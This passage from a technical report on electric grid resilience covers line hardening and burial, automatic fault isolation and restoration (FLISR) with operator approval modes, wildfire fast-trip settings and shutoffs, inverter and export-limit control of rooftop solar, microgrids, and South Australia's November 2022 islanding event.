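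Burial is also slow. Florida Power & Light (FPL) began a pilot in 2018 and had buried or strengthened about 3% of its laterals by the end of 2023. It expects the rest to take decades. Laterals account for $8.8 billion of the roughly $14.3 billion in its ten-year plan. According to FPL's rebuttal testimony, Florida's Office of Public Counsel, which represents customers, asked the regulator to limit the company to 1,100 buried laterals and 75 feeders a year. The settlement set a target of 1,100 lateral projects a year through 2028 and 1,200 after that, while feeder projects fall from 275 in 2026 to 50 a year from 2028. The advocate had reason to look closely at the spending because, as Warner and colleagues point out, regulated utilities earn a return on the capital they invest and so have an incentive to prefer expensive construction.

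### Substations, power plants and transformers

A flooded substation can cut off thousands of customers even if every line outside is intact. During Hurricane Ian, FPL shut down five substations before the water could destroy energised equipment, and at one of them the water reached five feet. The company now plans to raise equipment or build flood walls at seven sites for $68 million, about $9.7 million each. The evidence for these measures is weaker than for poles, because the company relies on past floods and doesn't compare protected and unprotected substations.

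Power plants protect against winter weather mostly with insulation, windbreaks and electric heating for exposed pipes such as sensing lines. The cost depends on how much of the plant stands outdoors. Texas lost far less generation in the January 2025 storm than in Storm Uri, but the two storms differed, so the smaller loss does not measure the effect of insulation alone.

Spare transformers shorten the recovery from almost any hazard, including flood, fire and internal failure, but they do not prevent damage. Manufacturers build the largest units to order, often with waits of more than a year, and each costs millions of dollars. A spare helps only if it matches the voltage and layout of the substation and a crew can get it there, so grid operators have to decide which failures they are preparing for.

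### Choosing which line to strengthen

No utility can harden everything at once. Engineers can estimate the benefit of a project with a fragility curve, which gives the chance that a piece of equipment fails at each level of stress. For a pole in wind, a common form is:

chance of failure = Φ(ln(*v*/*m*) / β)

Here *v* is the wind speed, *m* is the speed at which half of such poles fail, β sets how gradually the risk rises, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose β is 0.2, and *m* is 181 mph for an ageing pole and 213 mph for a stronger one. In a 120 mph wind, the ageing pole has a 2% chance of failing and the stronger pole 0.2%.

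A line fails if any of its poles fails. If each of its *n* poles fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of an outage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The comparison below uses FPL's averages of about 1,000 customers on a feeder and 40 on a lateral. The pole counts and the price of $10,000 per pole are illustrative.

| | Feeder | Lateral |
|---|---|---|
| Poles | 50 | 10 |
| Customers | 1,000 | 40 |
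| Cost of stronger poles | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance of outage before | 64% | 18% |
| Chance of outage after | 10% | 2% |
| Customers spared, on average | 540 | 6.5 |
| Customers spared per $100,000 | 108 | 6.5 |

Strengthening the feeder gives about 17 times as much benefit per dollar as strengthening the lateral. Customers on the lateral benefit too, since their power arrives through the feeder. A planner would repeat the calculation for other wind speeds, weight each result by how often that speed occurs, and account for the length of the outages and the importance of the customers. A lateral that serves a hospital could then rank higher.

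The same curves help explain the results from Irma, because they show that hardening reduces repair work more than outages in a very strong storm. In a 140 mph wind, the ageing pole's chance of failure rises to 10% and the stronger pole's to 1.8%. Using the stronger poles lowers the feeder's chance of an outage only from over 99% to about 60%, but it cuts the expected number of broken poles from five to about one.

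Florida Power & Light (FPL) ranks lines for burial largely by their outages in recent hurricanes and their tree-related and equipment outages over the past ten years. It also gives priority to regions with high hurricane risk and many customers. Past outages reflect the effects of trees and poor access, which a curve of failure probability against wind speed leaves out, but they can miss a weak line that no storm has yet hit. NASUCA (2025), an association of US consumer advocates, outlines a broader process that starts with an inventory of equipment and ranks projects against several objectives.

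### Whether hardening can replace automation

A utility could in theory rely on construction alone, since a line that never breaks needs no software to reroute power around the break. California's fire programme tests this directly. PG&E made its protective devices more sensitive on days of high fire risk, so that they disconnect a line faster when something touches it. Warner and colleagues found that this reduced ignitions from vegetation by 82% (confidence interval 67–90%). They reasonably assumed that burying lines would prevent all such ignitions.

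Burial therefore removes more risk on the lines it reaches but costs far more. PG&E extended the sensitive settings to all its high-risk lines within two years, while its plan to bury 10,000 miles would take much longer and leave the rest exposed. The study estimates that automatic protection, combined with deliberate shutoffs in the worst fire weather, could match the risk reduction of that plan with little or no burial and save about $30 billion. The estimate includes an approximate cost for the extra power cuts, but the only fire losses it counts are burned buildings, not deaths or harm from smoke. It also omits most of burial's benefits in other kinds of weather. Automation is therefore often a better purchase than hardening for reducing fire risk, though a utility may still want to bury its most dangerous lines.

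The effect of strengthening equipment against storms is harder to isolate. FPL's average outage fell from 5.4 days in Hurricane Wilma in 2005 to 2.1 days in Irma, but the company had added automatic switches as well as stronger poles, and the two storms were different. By the end of 2023, FPL had hardened or buried 76% of its feeders. Even with this hardening, it credited grid automation with avoiding about 824,000 customer outages in the 2024 hurricanes.

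Construction alone cannot keep the power on. If a tree brings down a hardened feeder, everyone beyond the break stays without power until a crew repairs it or a person or device switches them to another line. A stronger line also cannot make up for lost generation. Winter protection makes a plant less likely to fail, but if it does fail, other plants, batteries or load shedding must restore the balance between supply and demand within seconds.

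## Automatic switching on local lines

When a tree brings down a distribution line, many of the customers who lose power are on wires that are still intact. A utility can reconnect them before the repair by opening switches on both sides of the damage and supplying the far end from a neighbouring line. Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software does this remotely, often in less than a minute. In hot, dry and windy weather, however, a fallen live wire can start a fire, so utilities set equipment on the same lines to cut power sooner and leave it off until someone has checked the line.

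### How FLISR reroutes power

FLISR needs a line that switches divide into sections, and a tie switch, which is normally open and links the line to a neighbour. Take a line with four sections of 500 customers each, numbered outward from the substation. Switch A separates sections 1 and 2, switch B separates 2 and 3, and switch C separates 3 and 4. The tie switch is at the end of section 4. If a tree breaks the wire in section 2, the sequence runs as follows:

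1. The broken wire causes a short circuit, which draws a surge of current from the substation. The circuit breaker there trips and cuts off all 2,000 customers. Many faults are brief, as when a branch brushes a wire and falls clear, so the breaker closes again to test the line. After a few failed attempts it stays open.
2. The software locates the fault from sensors at the switches. EPRI's *Distribution Grid Resiliency* (2015) describes one method, which starts at the far end of the line and checks each switch in turn until it reaches one that carried the surge. The surge passed through A but never reached B or C, so the fault lies between A and B.
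3. The software opens A and B, which isolates section 2.
4. It checks whether the neighbouring line can carry sections 3 and 4. If they were drawing 3 MW before the fault and the neighbour has 4 MW to spare, it can take both. With 2 MW to spare, it can take only section 4, and switch C has to open as well.
5. It closes the tie switch, which restores sections 3 and 4, and closes the substation breaker, which restores section 1. The 500 customers in section 2 wait for a crew, which now knows where to look.

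Rooftop solar makes the capacity check harder. Panels shut down when the line loses power and take minutes to restart, so a section that drew 1 MW from the grid before the fault may need 1.5 MW when power returns. Brian Deaver, who manages research on distribution networks at EPRI, said in T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* (2026) that generation on a line "greatly complicates" the process.

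### Central and local designs

The simplest design uses reclosers, which are pole-mounted breakers that can close again by themselves, and needs no communication between them. In the loop that EPRI describes, a recloser partway along each line opens when it loses voltage from the substation, and a recloser at the tie point closes when one side loses voltage. The tie recloser has no information about where the fault is, so it may connect the healthy line to the fault. Engineers therefore set it to try closing only once and to stay open if that fails.

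Other designs use more information. Controllers at neighbouring switches can exchange measurements by radio and use them to select which switches to open or close. A computer in the substation can follow a plan for each section, written by an engineer after studying the line at peak load. Software in the control centre can follow similar rules or calculate the power flows in a model of the network. Central designs were the most common in EPRI's 2013 survey of utilities.

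A central system can compare several neighbouring lines and show control room operators each step, but it needs working communications and an accurate record of which switches are open. A recloser loop keeps working when the radio fails, but it cannot check whether the neighbouring line has spare capacity. Operators can neither watch nor stop the loop unless it also has a link to the control centre.

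### What control room operators can set

Oracle's *Setting the System FLISR Mode*, part of a manual for utility control software, describes the available switching modes. In disabled mode, the software produces no switching plan. In manual mode, which is confirmed control, it writes a plan that a control room operator must carry out. In automatic mode, it writes the plan and carries it out. In "restore only" mode, a line can supply a neighbouring line's customers but gets no automatic switching for its own faults. Operators can set a mode for the whole network or for one line, and if the two differ, the more cautious one applies. Oracle suggests disabled mode for lines with inadequate data or field equipment.

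In automatic mode, if the software predicts an overload, it does not act, and an operator has to review the plan, according to Oracle. If a switch fails to respond, the software can retry a set number of times before it marks the step as failed. During load shedding, a signal disables FLISR everywhere, and operators cannot return it to manual or automatic mode until the signal ends. This prevents FLISR from reconnecting customers whom the grid operator has just cut off.

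In automatic mode, the switching sequence finishes within a minute, which in practice is too fast for operators to intervene, so oversight depends largely on testing beforehand. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014), the Massachusetts utility NSTAR first ran all 166 of its schemes with operators approving each plan, then moved them to automatic mode in 2013. Georgia Power built a simulator to test the software and train operators without experimenting on live lines. Its parent, Southern Company, found that it needed 20 templates to cover its line layouts, while suppliers had offered two or three.

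### What waiting for approval costs

Suppose the repair in section 2 takes three hours. Without FLISR or manual switching, all 2,000 customers lose power for 180 minutes, a total of 360,000 customer-minutes. With FLISR, the 500 customers in section 2 still lose power for 180 minutes, a total of 90,000 customer-minutes. The other 1,500 lose power for one minute if the switching is automatic, or six minutes if an operator takes five minutes to approve it.

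| | Customer-minutes lost | Customers out for five minutes or more |
|---|---|---|
| No FLISR | 360,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed switching, 6 minutes | 99,000 | 2,000 |
| Automatic switching, 1 minute | 91,500 | 500 |

Waiting for an operator's approval adds 7,500 customer-minutes of interruption, about 2% of the original loss. It has a larger effect on the number of interruptions, because US utilities generally count only those that last at least five minutes. Automatic switching cuts the count from 2,000 to 500, while switching that waits for approval leaves it at 2,000. If the operator approved the plan in three minutes, the count would also fall to 500.

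The threshold matters because many US states tie utilities' earnings to such measures, so a utility can gain financially by removing the operator's approval even where customers would barely notice the difference. The case for automatic switching is stronger when many lines fail together. If 20 similar lines fail at once and one operator spends five minutes on each, the last line waits 100 minutes for approval, and its customers lose about 240,000 customer-minutes of power.

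### How well FLISR has worked

The U.S. Department of Energy studied 266 FLISR operations at five utilities between April 2013 and March 2014. The utilities estimated what would have happened without FLISR and compared this with what actually happened.

| | Customers interrupted: estimate without FLISR → actual | Reduction | Customer-minutes: estimate without FLISR → actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
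| Confirmed switching | 230,388 → 148,917 | 35% | 15.0 million → 7.9 million | 47% |
| Automatic switching | 231,799 → 104,781 | 55% | 20.7 million → 9.8 million | 53% |

As in the worked example, the switching mode affected the number of interruptions more than the minutes lost. Confirmed switching still prevented many counted interruptions, which suggests that operators often approved plans within five minutes.

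The study cannot isolate the effect of approval, because both the utilities and the outages differed. Houston's CenterPoint required approval throughout, while Duke, Pepco and Southern Company ran automatic systems. The utilities estimated that, without FLISR, outages would have averaged 65 minutes per customer in the group requiring approval and 89 minutes in the automatic group. Trees caused only a quarter of the outages, so the results mostly reflect ordinary faults and provide little evidence about major storms.

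The percentages are also more reliable than the study's headline totals. The summary reports that FLISR saved 38 million customer-minutes, but the savings in the detailed tables add up to 18 million. The summary's figure is also larger than the entire loss without FLISR, which the tables put at under 36 million.

More recent figures come mainly from utilities. Duke Energy Florida estimates that FLISR, which now covers 82% of its customers, prevented more than 280,000 extended outages and saved 300,000 hours without power in 2025. Spread over 2 million customers, the hours saved come to about 9 minutes each. The estimate depends on how long the company assumes customers would otherwise have waited for power to return.

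T&D World reports that PG&E spent $194 million to install FLISR on about 30% of its circuits and avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outages, worth $828.8 million. That values an hour of power at about $127 per customer, so the apparent return depends heavily on this assumed value and on the estimate of minutes saved. National Grid's coverage was much lower, with about 9% of its New York customers on FLISR circuits in March 2025 and a target of 60%.

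Deaver said that no standard performance tests exist for these systems, though EPRI is developing some. Without such tests, a utility can check whether a supplier's software works on its own lines but has no common benchmark for comparing products.

Standard reliability statistics can make FLISR look harmful. EPRI gives the example of a line whose 1,200 customers lose power four times in a year, for one, two, one and four hours. The average interruption lasts two hours. If FLISR spares half the customers in the first three outages, total interruption time falls by a quarter, from 9,600 to 7,200 customer-hours. But the average length of the remaining interruptions rises to 2.4 hours, because half of the shorter ones are no longer counted.

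The rules for excluding major storms create a similar problem. Pennsylvania, for example, let a utility leave a storm out of its statistics if the storm cut off 10% of customers. FLISR can keep the number just below such a threshold, so the storm counts and the utility's annual record looks worse. EPRI found that this had happened to at least two utilities.

### Why FLISR can fail in a major storm

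FLISR depends on an intact route around the damage. If a second tree breaks section 4 of the example line, power from the neighbouring line cannot reach section 3, and 1,500 customers instead of 500 have to wait for crews. If the storm also damages the neighbouring line, the tie switch is no use. Even if that line is intact, it may have no spare capacity after picking up customers from elsewhere. Some FLISR software also cannot handle several faults at once. EPRI concluded that automatic restoration helps in minor and major storms but adds nothing once the damage is catastrophic.

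Duke Energy Florida nevertheless estimates that FLISR saved 1.8 million customer-hours of outage during Hurricane Helene in 2024. It also reports savings for Milton. These savings do not contradict EPRI, because a hurricane can destroy lines in one district and cause scattered faults in another.

Communications are another weak point. NSTAR found gaps in radio coverage when it installed its switches, and the U.S. Department of Energy concluded that the communication network has to be more resilient than the power lines it controls. TRC, an engineering consultancy, warns that mobile phone networks can fail in the same widespread outages that FLISR is supposed to manage. Growing trees can also weaken a radio link that worked when engineers first tested it.

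The switches rely on batteries when the line is dead. Utilities in EPRI's research sized these batteries to last from one to 48 hours. A long outage can drain a battery so deeply that it will not recharge, and some switches cannot operate without one. Heat also shortens battery life. As a general rule, every 8°C rise halves it, so a battery that lasts ten years at 25°C would last about five at 33°C. If a storm breaks the pole, replacement parts for the switch can take three to six months to arrive.

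Fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR) software can be dangerous even when it works correctly, if its records of the network are inaccurate. During a storm, crews open and close switches by hand, and the software's map may not show these changes. FLISR could then overload a line or cut off customers by mistake. It could also send power into a wire lying on the ground, or towards a line where people are working.

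Supporters of leaving FLISR on argue that crews and the public should treat every fallen wire as live anyway, since ordinary reclosers can also restore power without warning. Crews already have procedures for disabling automatic switching on a line before they work on it. But after a large storm, many workers come from other utilities and may not know which lines switch automatically. Safety then depends on training and on people following the procedures under pressure.

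EPRI leaves each utility to decide whether to keep automatic restoration on during storms, and their practices differ. Of the eight utilities whose replies EPRI lists from its 2013 survey, four left it on in all storms. Three turned it off, two of them only after the weather had passed and restoration work had begun. The eighth opened some reclosers before a major storm and blocked them from closing, to reduce the risk of a live wire on the ground that no protective device would disconnect. Turning FLISR off after the wind has dropped seems a sensible compromise, because it allows fast switching while faults are happening and prevents it when most crews are out.

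### Cutting power faster in fire weather

Fires from electrical equipment account for only about 3.9% of the land that burns in the United States on average, according to PNNL, a national laboratory. But they tend to start in strong winds and often near towns, so they can be unusually destructive. Warner and colleagues note that electrical equipment ignited nine of California's 20 most destructive wildfires. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after wildfires left it with $30 billion in liabilities.

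A relay near the substation normally trips after a short delay, so that a fuse closer to the fault can act first and cut off fewer customers. During that delay, current keeps flowing into the fault and can throw sparks into dry grass. Fast-trip settings make the relay more sensitive and remove most of the delay. *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, a guide from California's utility regulator, the CPUC, says these settings cut power within a tenth of a second. At the same current, a 0.1-second fault releases a tenth as much heat as a one-second fault.

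The faster setting also causes more and larger outages. A relay may cut off a whole line for a fault that a fuse would have confined to one street, or for a branch that would have fallen off the line harmlessly.

Utilities can also disable automatic reclosing, because each attempt to restore power sends another surge into any remaining fault. Someone then has to check the line before switching it back on. Filsinger Energy Partners' *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) reviewed 39 company reports on fires that started between March and September 2025. In five cases, the suspected cause was restoring power to a line that still had a fault after contact with vegetation. A FLISR error could start a fire in the same way during a dry summer, whereas in wet weather it would only trip another breaker.

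Some broken wires draw too little current to trip even a sensitive relay, especially on dry ground. PG&E has equipped about 2,000 devices with software that recognises the electrical pattern of an arc. The *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) estimates that the software probably prevented 45 ignitions in 2025.

People decide when fast-trip settings should apply, but the equipment operates automatically once they are on. San Diego Gas & Electric has used such settings since about 2010 and turns them on remotely when it expects extreme fire weather. Southern California Edison began using them in 2018. PG&E started with a pilot on 11,500 miles of line in 2021 and reached full use the next year. Utilities cannot warn customers of these outages because they cannot predict when something like a falling branch will hit a line.

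### Planned shutoffs

In the most dangerous weather, California utilities turn lines off before anything touches them, a practice they call a public safety power shutoff. Meteorologists use weather models to forecast where strong winds and dry vegetation will coincide, and managers decide which lines to turn off. People can control shutoffs manually, with support from software, because a forecast gives them hours or days to decide. Southern California Edison calls shutoffs a measure of last resort.

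Outsiders can also examine a record of each decision. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2025) covers how the company decided to shut off power in June 2025, which customers lost power, what notices it sent and what damage or hazards it found on the lines.

Damage found after a shutoff is the main evidence that it was worthwhile. PG&E counts 1,442 cases of damage or hazards in 31 shutoffs over seven years, or about 47 per shutoff. Any of these could have started a fire if the line had been live, but many would not have. Using its own risk models, the company also estimates that shutoffs remove 95% of the risk of catastrophic fire in extreme weather.

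Advance notice is a major advantage of shutoffs over fast-trip settings, but only if customers receive it. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a history of notification problems at the state's large utilities, including in a shutoff that Southern California Edison began on 2 January 2025.

### Fires avoided and outages caused

Estimates of the effect on fires vary because they count different things.

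| Estimate | What it compares | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Warner and colleagues | Ignitions from vegetation on high-risk days, with and without fast-trip settings | 82% |
| PG&E, for 2024 | Reportable ignitions on lines with fast-trip settings on, compared with the 2018–2020 average | 65% |
| PG&E, through 2025 | Rate of ignitions in elevated fire conditions on protected lines, before and after the settings and arc detection | 69% |
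| PG&E, for 2025 | All reportable ignitions in high-risk districts, compared with the three years before full use of the settings | 58% |

Filsinger Energy Partners, which monitors PG&E for the state regulator, also puts the fast-trip programme's effectiveness at 65%. PG&E's own comparisons, including the 2024 figure it published separately, do not isolate the effect of the settings from other changes, such as those in weather, tree clearance and buried lines.

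Warner and colleagues went further to separate these effects. They trained a machine-learning model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to predict each line's daily risk without the newer fire measures. They then compared high-risk days before and after fast-trip settings came into use, controlling for predicted risk, tree clearance and other measures. They attribute about 80% of the reduction in vegetation ignitions to the settings. This estimate depends on the risk model being right, and the confidence interval does not include that uncertainty.

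By this estimate, 18% of the ignition risk on high-risk days remains. One fire in a severe windstorm can do more damage than many smaller ones, so utilities that use fast-trip settings still need shutoffs.

In 2025 PG&E recorded 57 reportable ignitions in high-risk districts, the fewest since its records began in 2015. Only one burned 10 acres or more, compared with 11 in 2024 and four in 2023. Such small numbers can change a lot from year to year, and the weather in 2025 was milder.

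The drawback of fast-trip settings is that customers lose power. The settings cover 44,000 miles of PG&E's lines and 2 million customers. In 2025 the average customer in a fast-trip outage waited 137 minutes for power to return. According to Filsinger Energy Partners, improvements over the past few years have cut the average number of customers affected per outage by 15% and the average outage length by 29%.

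PG&E's overall reliability worsened over the same decade. Excluding major event days, the average customer's annual time without power rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024, then fell to 224 in 2025, which still put the company in the worst quarter of US utilities. The rise began well before the first pilot of fast-trip settings in 2021 and includes planned outages, so the settings can explain only part of it.

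Customers in fire-prone areas bear most of these outages, though they also gain the most from avoiding a fire. Power cuts are especially dangerous for people who rely on electric medical equipment. In 2025, PG&E provided more than 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones to customers at risk from fast-trip outages and shutoffs. The company can face billions of dollars in liability for a fire, but its customers bear much of the losses from an outage. Warner and colleagues warn that liability and public relations push utilities to reduce ignitions towards zero, so regulators have to weigh the outages as well.

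Regulators need to know who loses power in fast-trip outages. Since November 2021, PG&E has had to file monthly reports on every such outage. Its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) describes the requirement to list the customers affected. California's three large utilities proposed a common annual report that would have classed shutoffs as unplanned outages and given fast-trip outages no separate category. Consumer advocates and local governments objected. RCRC, which represents rural counties, had argued for years that existing reports hid the effect of fast-trip settings on the counties' residents.

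The regulator largely agreed with them in August 2026. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026) requires utilities to identify fast-trip outages and shutoffs separately, and to give the start time, end time and number of medically vulnerable customers for each. They must also explain whether changes to the settings contributed to repeated outages on the same lines. The first reports are due in the summer of 2027.

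## Software control of rooftop solar, batteries and microgrids

Customers own the solar panels and batteries behind their meters, which far outnumber the switches and relays that utilities own on their lines. By late 2025 South Australia had over 350,000 homes with solar and almost 60,000 with batteries, according to *Powering ahead* (2025), a bulletin from SA Power Networks, the state's electricity distributor. A control room operator who spent ten seconds adjusting each solar system would need about 40 days of nonstop work to adjust them all once, while a passing cloud changes their output within minutes.

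Software controls distributed energy resources, which include small generators, batteries and controllable appliances on the distribution network. Modern inverters have built-in rules for responding to the voltage and frequency they measure. A network company can also send them limits over the internet, and an aggregator can operate many customers' devices as a group, called a virtual power plant. A microgrid has its own controller, which can separate a town centre or a hospital from the main grid.

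### Voltage curves in inverters

Power flowing out of a house raises the voltage at its connection. On a mild, sunny day most roofs on a street export at once, and the voltage can climb past the legal limit. An inverter can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which it does by shifting the timing of its current relative to the voltage. The inverter follows a preset curve that sets how much reactive power it absorbs or supplies at each voltage, so it needs no outside signal.

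SA Power Networks' *Solar inverter settings* gives the mandatory curve for South Australia:

| Voltage at the inverter | Reactive power, as a share of the inverter's rating |
|---|---|
| 207 V | Supplies 44% |
| 220–240 V | None |
| 258 V | Absorbs 60% |

Between these points the response follows a straight line. Above 240 V the formula is:

share absorbed = 60% × (voltage − 240) / 18

At 249 V the inverter absorbs reactive power equal to 30% of its rating. For a unit rated at 5 kVA (kilovolt-amperes, which combine real and reactive power), that is 1.5 kVA. Real and reactive power combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle, so the unit can still deliver √(5² − 1.5²), or 4.77 kW, of real power. Its owner loses less than 5%, and only when the panels are producing close to the maximum. The US standard, IEEE 1547-2018, requires inverters to follow their reactive power setting even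 when this reduces real power output. Narang, Mahmud and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Issues Related to IEEE Std 1547-2018 Requirements*, report that most owners lose very little energy as a result.

If the voltage keeps rising, a second South Australian curve reduces the inverter's real power from 100% of its rating at 253 V to 20% at 260 V. The inverter disconnects if the voltage averages more than 258 V for ten minutes or exceeds 265 V for one second. The sloping curves make disconnection less likely, and a gradual reduction on many roofs disturbs the grid less than a sudden loss.

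This control is fully automatic, so people influence it by choosing the curve. The 2003 version of the US standard prohibited small generators from regulating voltage. The 2018 version required them to have the capability but let each jurisdiction decide whether to use it. The most common approach is to use one set of settings across a utility's whole territory, according to Narang and colleagues. PPL Electric's *Volt/VAR Curve & Ride-Through Settings Guidelines* describes calculating a separate curve for each inverter from its size, location and voltage history. In simulations of three distribution lines, a voltage curve greatly increased how much solar one line could accept, but a simpler setting, which keeps reactive power in fixed proportion to output, worked better on the other two.

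### Export limits that change with the network

An inverter measures the voltage at its own terminals but not the load on the transformer it shares with neighbouring homes. Network companies have therefore capped how much each customer may export, and a fixed cap has to be low enough for the worst hour of the year. South Australia's cap was 5 kW per phase (most houses have one phase, some have three). In September 2021 SA Power Networks cut it to 1.5 kW for new systems in congested areas, although the network there could usually have taken more.

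SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports on a trial of the alternative, a limit that moves between 1.5 and 10 kW per phase:

1. Every 15 minutes during daylight, software uses weather data to estimate each customer's consumption and solar output. It adds up the results for each of more than 75,000 local transformers.
2. It compares each total with the reverse flow that the transformer's area can take before voltages rise too high. The company has few measurements at this level, so engineers modelled typical networks and assigned every transformer to a category.
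3. It divides the spare capacity equally among the customers on flexible limits. If a small system cannot use its full share, the software redistributes the rest.
4. A server publishes the limits, and each customer's equipment collects its own and keeps exports below it. The household can still use as much of its own solar power as it likes.
5. If the equipment loses contact with the server, it falls back to 1.5 kW.

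Suppose a transformer has 30 kW to spare for five customers, one with a 3 kW system and four with 10 kW systems. An equal share is 6 kW each. The first customer can use only 3 kW, so the software divides the remaining 3 kW among the other four, who get 6.75 kW each. Equal shares are easy to defend but waste some capacity, because customers at the far end of a line raise the voltage more than those near the transformer.

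AusNet, a network company in Victoria, tried a slower method in the same project. It recalculated limits once a week from smart-meter measurements and sent each device 24 hourly limits every day. The measurements gave AusNet better data on each customer's voltage, but it could not adjust the limits for the weather on the day.

In South Australia, devices had an export limit of 10 kW or their full capacity 99.4% of the time, slightly better than the 98% SA Power Networks had expected. The 99.4% figure comes from the first few customers to share the network's spare capacity. In *Solar Flexible Exports*, the company warns that the capacity available to each customer will fall as more people join, gradually for most but sharply for a small group.

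Control room operators can override the calculated limits in an emergency. Otherwise the system runs unattended, which makes it a case of supervised control.

### How a microgrid separates and reconnects

Voltage curves and export limits do not help customers during a blackout. Ordinary solar inverters shut down then, partly to avoid energising a wire that a crew is repairing. A microgrid can keep running because a switch disconnects it from the main grid, and at least one of its power sources, usually a battery or an engine, can set voltage and frequency by itself. A house with a suitable battery and switch is the smallest kind of microgrid.

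A town centre might be using 500 kW one evening when a storm brings down its supply line. Its battery can deliver 300 kW and holds 1,200 kWh.

1. **Detect.** A relay measures voltage or frequency outside its limits. An operator can also order the separation beforehand, when a storm is on its way.
2. **Disconnect.** The controller opens the switch, and the battery's inverter changes from following the grid's frequency to setting its own.
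3. **Balance.** The battery cannot carry 500 kW, so the controller immediately drops at least 200 kW of demand. At 300 kW the battery lasts four hours. If the controller keeps only a clinic, a shelter and the water pumps, at 100 kW, it lasts twelve. The next day the panels may produce more than the town and the battery can take, and the controller then raises the frequency slightly, which makes the solar inverters reduce their output.
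4. **Reconnect.** When the main grid recovers, the controller adjusts the battery until voltage, frequency and the timing of the cycles match on both sides of the switch, and then closes it. Closing it out of step would cause a damaging surge.

People decide in advance which customers to keep supplied and how much battery charge to hold in reserve. They can change those decisions during a long outage, but the first few steps happen too fast for them to intervene.

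Stored energy is the main constraint after a severe storm. A 10 kWh home battery lasts about a day if the household keeps to 400 watts, enough for a fridge, some lights and an internet connection. After Winter Storm Fern, parts of Mississippi waited nearly two weeks for power, so a household there would have needed sun on clear panels, or a generator, to recharge its battery. A town microgrid also needs its local wires intact, because a battery in the town centre cannot supply houses beyond a line that ice has brought down.

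### South Australia as an electrical island, November 2022

Most of South Australia went through the same four steps in November 2022, on a far larger scale. At 16:39 on 12 November, a transmission tower failed near Tailem Bend, south-east of Adelaide, tripping the two main lines it carried towards Victoria. Their flow moved to a weaker line, and that line's overload protection disconnected it. According to *Trip of South East* (2023), the official report by the market operator, AEMO, the separation was complete about two seconds after the first fault. The only remaining link to Victoria was a direct-current line, which could carry power but could not help steady the frequency in this case.

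Thunderstorms were crossing the state that day, and ElectraNet, the state's transmission company, blamed severe weather for the damage in its *Wednesday 23 November update*. After investigating, it pointed to highly corrosive soil around the tower's footing. It found that the wind nearby had stayed below the destructive level and concluded that weather was not the main cause, though it was still studying exactly how the tower failed when AEMO reported in May 2023. The storms did make the following week harder by damaging local lines and disrupting phone and internet services, in outages that affected 163,000 customers.

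The lost lines had been carrying about 280 MW out of the island to Victoria and the state's south-eastern corner, so the island's frequency jumped to 50.53 Hz. Power plants and large batteries responded automatically and brought it below 50.2 Hz in under two minutes. No customer lost power because of the separation.

Rooftop solar responded less reliably. Australian inverters should reduce output in proportion to the rise in frequency between 50.25 and 52 Hz, which means a cut of about 15% at 50.53 Hz. Only 21% of inverters built to the 2015 standard did this as specified, compared with 37% of those built to the 2020 standard, though the 2020 sample was small.

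#### Why the market operator had solar switched off

The sunny days that followed posed a harder problem. According to AEMO's models, a severe fault near Adelaide could disconnect 32% of the state's rooftop solar at once, along with 13% of demand. For 17 November, AEMO forecast about 1,600 MW of rooftop output and estimated a net loss of 260 MW from such a fault.

AEMO set the largest sudden loss it would risk on the island at 190 MW. A power plant unit that had to stay on could account for 110 MW, which left 80 MW for solar. AEMO soon lowered the solar allowance to 70 MW because one large battery was on the other side of the break. Its engineers later found units that could run at lower output, which raised the allowance to 110 MW on 17 and 19 November but meant more manual work to manage reserves. To stay within these allowances, AEMO had to have some solar switched off before a fault could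 trip it.

AEMO has no direct control over rooftop solar, so it ordered ElectraNet to keep demand on the grid above a threshold, which ranged from 714 to 855 MW. ElectraNet passed the order on to SA Power Networks, which chose what to switch off. For smaller systems installed since September 2020, SA Power Networks had to instruct "relevant agents", companies that can disconnect a customer's system remotely. AEMO based the order on demand because nobody could measure total rooftop output in real time. AEMO's forecasting software also overestimated how much solar had gone offline, and staff had to enter corrected figures by hand.

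SA Power Networks used four methods, in this order:

| Method | Solar capacity covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA commands to systems above about 200 kW | 244 MW | Worked as expected, usually within 20 minutes |
| Orders to relevant agents, for smaller systems installed since September 2020 | 517 MW | 25–42% of systems responded |
| Flexible export limits set to zero | Under 1 MW | 37–50% of approved systems responded |
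| Raising the voltage on local lines until inverters disconnect | All solar on those lines | At least two-thirds of the total reduction |

The 25–42% figure for relevant agents combines their own reports with an estimate that installers had set up only 51% of the systems properly. AEMO checked this figure against smart-meter data and found that 35–53% of systems had stopped exporting, which is an upper bound because some homes would not have been exporting anyway. Some agents achieved 80–90%, while others achieved 10–20%, about what the raised voltage would have produced without them. All the agents below 50% relied on customers' own internet connections.

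Raising the voltage high enough triggers the inverters' own protection, so some of them trip. This worked even where phones and the internet were down, because it needed only a link to the substation. The method is crude in that it cannot exempt individual houses on a line, and it may have reduced the frequency support available from home batteries by up to 30%. AEMO judged that without it the island would probably not have stayed secure on at least three of the six days when solar had to be cut.

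SA Power Networks cut off more solar than it needed to because it used switching programs that its staff had written in advance for the whole state. These covered an area still connected to Victoria, and operators had no time to edit them. Solar in that area was less than 5% of the state's total.

The reductions lasted between about four and ten hours a day and reached roughly 410 MW on 17 November. AEMO estimates the reduction on 13 November at 400–600 MW. The range is wide because the estimate compares forecast with actual demand on a day of broken cloud. The state reconnected on 19 November, after crews had hung one of the lines from a temporary structure. Frequency services had cost an estimated A$31.1 million by 26 November. AEMO concluded that it had met every security requirement. It was reviewing its own operation, but the island did run for a week without a general blackout.

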